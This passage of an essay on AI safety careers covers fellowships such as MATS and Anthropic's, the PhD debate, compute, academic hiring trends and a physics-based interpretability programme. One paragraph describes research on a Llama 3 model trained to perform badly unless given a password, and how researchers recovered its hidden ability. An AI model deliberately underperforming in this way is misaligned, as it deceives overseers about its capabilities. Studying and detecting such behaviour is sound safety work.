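Other surveys also suggest that independence is the scarce quality. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers' main difficulty was finding people who could own and lead work. In MATS's 2024 *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by contrast, company safety teams were keenest on experienced people who could get through a long backlog of experiments. Teichman's interviewees still wanted such people, but most of the technical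 organisations expected people who can open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work.

For *Survey results* (2025), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. The leaders named six training programmes more than once, all of them courses or fellowships rather than degrees. Several said that a course or fellowship could be enough for someone with talent or a few years' relevant experience, but they made an exception for technical research, the kind of job Tegmark's students got. The leaders also strongly recommended publishing work where employers can see it. 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask and wrote up the answers to encourage job hunters, so the survey is better evidence of what some leaders value than of whom they hire.

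Anthropic does not require its fellows to have a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. A fellowship can itself become a credential. Of the 123 people who replied to a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more willing to reply.

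### What happens to the fellows

Published outcomes for short programmes look good, but the programmes collected most of the data themselves. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of the first four MATS cohorts. Of the 72 people who replied, 78% were working on alignment, including 29% who were doing research independently, which can mean a funded project or a gap between jobs. Only 46% of alumni replied, which implies that there were about 157 in all. The share of all alumni working on alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were, to 90%, if all of them were.

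In an advertisement for new applicants, MATS now reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded start-ups in the field that are still active. It also says that more than 200 alumni work at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Anthropic began its own fellowship programme as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work full-time at the company. If that share held for all 200, at least 70 people would join in under two years. Tegmark's group sent one member to Anthropic, or two if Gurnee is counted. Fellowships therefore operate on a much larger scale than any one professor can.

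The 35% does not measure how much the fellows learned, because the programme is partly a long job interview. Anthropic selects the fellows, watches them work for months and then decides whom to hire, which is useful to the company even if the programme teaches them nothing.

Selection is a problem for all these figures. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. People selected this way might have found jobs without the programme. Comparing narrowly accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones would give a fairer estimate of what the programme adds.

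The field may also be training more people than it can employ. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026. That is several times the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada each year. The comparison is rough, since some fellows study policy and one person can do two fellowships. If organisations lack supervisors, many of these fellows will have trouble finding a place to continue.

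### Whether to do a PhD

Adam Gleave, who wrote a paper with Michaud in 2020, made the best-known defence of the doctorate in this field in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024). He argued that a PhD is a strong way to learn how to develop and judge research ideas, which a research lead has to do. He thought that engineering jobs and independent research were usually much worse at teaching this. He added that much of what people dislike about PhDs comes with any open-ended research.

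Gleave did not recommend a PhD for most people. He advised people who want to become very good at running experiments to join a strong team as research engineers. His claim is therefore about the few people who will set the direction for others, whom hiring managers have the most trouble finding.

Supporters also mention more basic skills, such as comparing a method with a proper baseline, repeating an experiment with different random starting points and reporting uncertainty. Kantamneni and Engels's comparison of sparse autoencoders with simpler probes depended on this kind of care.

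Few of the objections to Gleave's post are about the quality of the training. One reader replied that almost everyone they knew who avoided a PhD did so for personal reasons or because they expected powerful AI soon. Another common objection was the risk of depression.

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* is more sceptical. It points out that a doctorate takes three to seven years, a long time for anyone who expects AI to change quickly. It also argues that employers in machine learning and AI safety care about good work rather than degrees, and cites the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic as people without a graduate degree. Two successful people don't show that most others could do the same, and Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, has a doctorate.

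A third view is that a PhD is a place to work out what to do next. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* was written partly for people who had just finished MATS without a firm plan. It argued that a doctorate is often better than doing research alone, and that even people who would prefer a job should consider applying because the job market is competitive. In this view, the PhD follows the fellowship rather than competing with it, while Gurnee combined the two.

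The best argument against a PhD in interpretability is that the field can change direction before a student finishes. Someone who began a four-year doctorate on sparse autoencoders in early 2024 would still have been working on it in 2026, after Google DeepMind's team had changed direction. A student with broad training could switch topics, as Michaud and Engels did, but one who needed to work at a company to learn which problems mattered would have lost years.

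Gurnee, who took a doctorate, and Fraser-Taliente, who came through a fellowship, both invented important methods at Anthropic. Gleave may still be right about the average, but nobody has compared similar people who took the two routes. Supporters of the PhD admit that part of its apparent success may come from admissions committees choosing people who were likely to become good researchers anyway.

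Teichman's interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior people who carry out experiments within two to five years, and to make judgment about which experiments to run more valuable. If they are right, the case for a PhD is stronger, because a PhD gives practice in that judgment. It is also more urgent to question, because someone who starts one now might finish after the change has happened.

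### Computing power and access to models

MATS gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, and Anthropic gives each of its fellows about $15,000. The National Science Foundation supports IAIFI, the physics and AI institute based at MIT, with $4.98 million a year, up from $4 million, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*. Researchers at five universities share that grant. If they spent all of it on computing, it would fund about 28 people at Anthropic's rate.

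The second stage of training a natural language autoencoder for an open Gemma model took 576 processor-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at a rental price of $3 an hour. A well-funded student could afford that but not the same experiment on Claude Opus, and Anthropic would not hand over the model anyway.

Open models are good enough for a lot of research. Anthropic tells applicants that fellows will mainly use outside resources, such as open-source models and the public interfaces to commercial ones. So even people Anthropic pays and supervises work largely with models that a student elsewhere could use, which is good evidence that universities can still contribute. Michaud's own work depended on this openness. He tested the quanta theory on EleutherAI's Pythia models, which were released with copies from many points in training.

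Neither a doctorate nor a fellowship prepares people very well for building safety into a product, which Teichman's interviewees distinguished from safety research. A company that makes its model refuse more harmful requests, for example, has to avoid making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to the MATS account, nobody can study this outside the leading companies, which mostly give such jobs to engineers they already employ.

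### Publishing and criticising

Companies publish much of their trainees' work. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. Anthropic reported in an earlier advertisement that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The drop may only mean that recent fellows are still writing, or that the company changed what it counts. A university student normally has to publish to get a degree, and can submit a disappointing result without asking a company first.

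People outside universities have also contributed to criticism of company methods. Google DeepMind researchers advised the MIT study of sparse autoencoders, and a MATS team raised the most serious doubts about natural language autoencoders. Both critiques depended on something a company had chosen to release, so companies could limit this kind of criticism by releasing less.

Students who hope for a job at a company might also soften their criticism of it. Kantamneni's experience suggests that they need not worry much about criticising its methods. He co-led a study that cast doubt on an encouraging result from Anthropic, and Anthropic employed him by the end of the same year. The same does not apply to criticising a company's right to build its products, which a professor with a permanent post can clearly do more freely.

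### Tegmark's campaign and his students' employers

Tegmark uses that advantage as chair of the Future of Life Institute. In March 2023, the institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025, it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far exceed people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developing it would be safe, and strong public support. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which employ former students of his, both build the most advanced models they can, so Tegmark is campaigning to stop some of their work.

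The students' research is easier to reconcile with the campaign than their choice of employer is. Scientists could hardly agree that a superintelligence was safe without some way to examine it, and interpretability might provide one. Tegmark has worked on interpretability himself. Any disagreement between him and his students is about whether to do the research inside companies that are racing each other. It is not known whether he tried to talk any of them out of joining one.

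Jan Leike has argued for working inside AI companies. He co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. He resigned in 2024, complaining publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and then joined Anthropic. In its advertisement for fellows, Anthropic quotes him recommending the programme as a chance to work with leading researchers on "one of the world's most pressing problems". He evidently thinks that which company a researcher joins matters more than whether they join one.

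Researchers also have a practical reason to work inside companies, because they get access that outsiders lack. Kantamneni's work on auditing Claude and Engels's work on the Gemini probes both depended on it.

A commenter on *Talent needs in technical AI safety* argued that junior employees who care about safety have almost no power to change OpenAI and could do more good elsewhere, and that the company can point to them as proof that it takes safety seriously. The commenter also considered the reply that, after several public scandals, anyone who joins OpenAI now probably knows what they are getting into. This reply addresses the worry that recruits are naive, but not their lack of power.

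People who train for safety work can end up making models more capable. In its 2024 survey, MATS listed three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, though one combined this with alignment. Three is a small share of the roughly 157 alumni, but more than half of them had not replied.

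The successes at Anthropic and Google will not settle the argument. A cheap, accurate detector of cyberattacks makes Gemini both safer to use and easier to sell. People who think the companies will build these models regardless will count both as progress, but someone who thinks the models should not exist may see the easier sales as a harm. The papers also don't show whether Gurnee, Kantamneni or Engels has ever changed a decision to train or release a model, which is the kind of influence the commenter thought junior staff lacked.

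### Are companies emptying the universities?

Even people who approve of the companies might worry that they hire too many of the people who would otherwise teach. The widest evidence is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. It covers the first jobs of people with new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada:

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Share in industry |
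|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Stanford HAI concluded that these figures challenge the popular story of a "brain drain". The number of graduates entering industry hardly changed after 2022, while 66 of the 80 additional graduates went to academia. The report's headline mistakenly describes industry's share, rather than the number, as flat. The shares exclude people who were unemployed, self-employed or in other work. Including them, industry's share in 2024 was 63%.

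I am cautious about calling this a lasting change. Newer figures in the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* cover all computing doctorates rather than AI alone. Among 63 departments that reported every year, the share of graduates from American universities who went into industry fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Across all departments, 61.7% of graduates with known jobs went into industry in 2025, but the association had no job information for 578 of 2,093 graduates, so the true share could be anywhere from 45% to 72%.

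These surveys would also miss most of Tegmark's students, because the surveys go to computing departments, and Michaud and Liu took doctorates in physics. Kantamneni joined Anthropic with no documented doctorate. A company can therefore hire a promising researcher away from a university without affecting the statistics on new PhDs.

Losing professors would do more damage than losing graduates, because each professor can train several students. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 90% of responding departments reported that at least one faculty member had left that year. But a big department can lose one person in an ordinary year, and the departments also expected to increase their hiring of assistant professors by about 11.5% the next year.

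Some researchers chose universities in 2026. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models represent concepts, became an assistant professor at Boston University in July, and Alex Damian, who studies the mathematics of how AI systems learn, took a post at MIT. John (2026) announced both moves in *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian*. Both came from research fellowships at Harvard's Kempner Institute, so neither was returning to academia from a company. They can now supervise their own students, as can Liu at Tsinghua University. Fel left the same institute for Goodfire in 2026.

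### An attempt to start new physics groups

Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit formerly called PIBBSS, is trying to create more groups like Tegmark's. Its internal research division, PIRAMID, uses statistical physics to study neural networks. Statistical physics explains large-scale behaviour, such as the pressure of a gas, without following every particle, and the organisation hopes to explain a network without following every weight. PIRAMID is part of a wider programme called Physics-Informed Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability (PIAMI).

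Principles of Intelligence announced in *Introducing PIRAMID* that PIAMI had begun to incubate new research groups at universities, but did not name any. PIRAMID, whose funders include the UK's AI Security Institute, has three teams, which work on theory, interpretability tools and artificial data with a known structure. The data team is led by Ari Brill, whose mathematics Michaud and his colleagues used in their work on feature manifolds.

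The programme's April 2026 workshop brought together physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and interpretability researchers, including speakers from Harvard, MIT, Berkeley and the Hebrew University. Several had worked with Tegmark's students. Jamie Simon and Daniel Kunin had written a paper with Michaud that year, and Logan Riggs Smith had studied the errors of sparse autoencoders with Engels and Tegmark. Gaia Grosso, from IAIFI, presented a method that finds rare signals in particle physics and might also detect unusual activity inside a language model.

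*Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*, the account by the organiser, Principles of Intelligence, reports that many participants had only a partial picture of AI safety research, that some talks covered only physics or only interpretability, and that many discussions turned into lectures. Afterwards, many people expressed interest in collaborating or changing field. Interest at the end of a good week is weak evidence that anyone will start a research group, which requires money, students and an academic post.

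Like the MIT group, PIRAMID used modular addition as a test case. It found that the directions in a network that matter most during training matched the circular patterns the network uses to add. The match improved fastest around when grokking began. Removing these directions sharply reduced accuracy.

Another experiment used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had been trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers used fewer than 64 prompts to find a small change to the model that recovered 85% of its hidden performance without the password. The team calls itself small, so this is a useful example of what a group outside the big companies can do with an open model.

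Like the MIT group, PIRAMID's researchers are also trying to design networks that are easier to interpret from the start. They estimate that their design costs about ten times as much to train as an ordinary network of the same quality, and they have tried it at one billion parameters. A company would need a very good reason to pay ten times as much for a leading model, but a university group can study the idea for years before anyone has to pay for training at that scale.

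Other funders are supporting similar work. The Simons Foundation has started a collaboration of researchers from physics, computer science, neuroscience, mathematics and statistics who study AI as a complex physical system. Like PIAMI, it should give physics students who are curious about AI more options beyond Tegmark's group.

### What five students can show

Two of the five students on Tegmark's list joined Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The five were far from a random sample of people who might pass through such a group, because MIT and Tegmark had selected them. Even with a random sample of five, a 95% confidence interval for the share who join those two companies would run from about 5% to 85%.

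There is also no comparison group. Measuring what Tegmark added would require following similar students who applied at the same time and went to other supervisors or straight to a company. It would also require counting those who left the field. The list of former junior IAIFI members, for example, includes people at the trading firms Renaissance Technologies and Jump Trading, and one at a drug company.

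The MIT figure doesn't show whether Tegmark's group differs from a fellowship in how likely its members are to join a company. If each of his five students had a 35% chance of joining one of the two companies, the same as an Anthropic fellow's chance of joining Anthropic, there would be a 57% chance that two or more of them joined.
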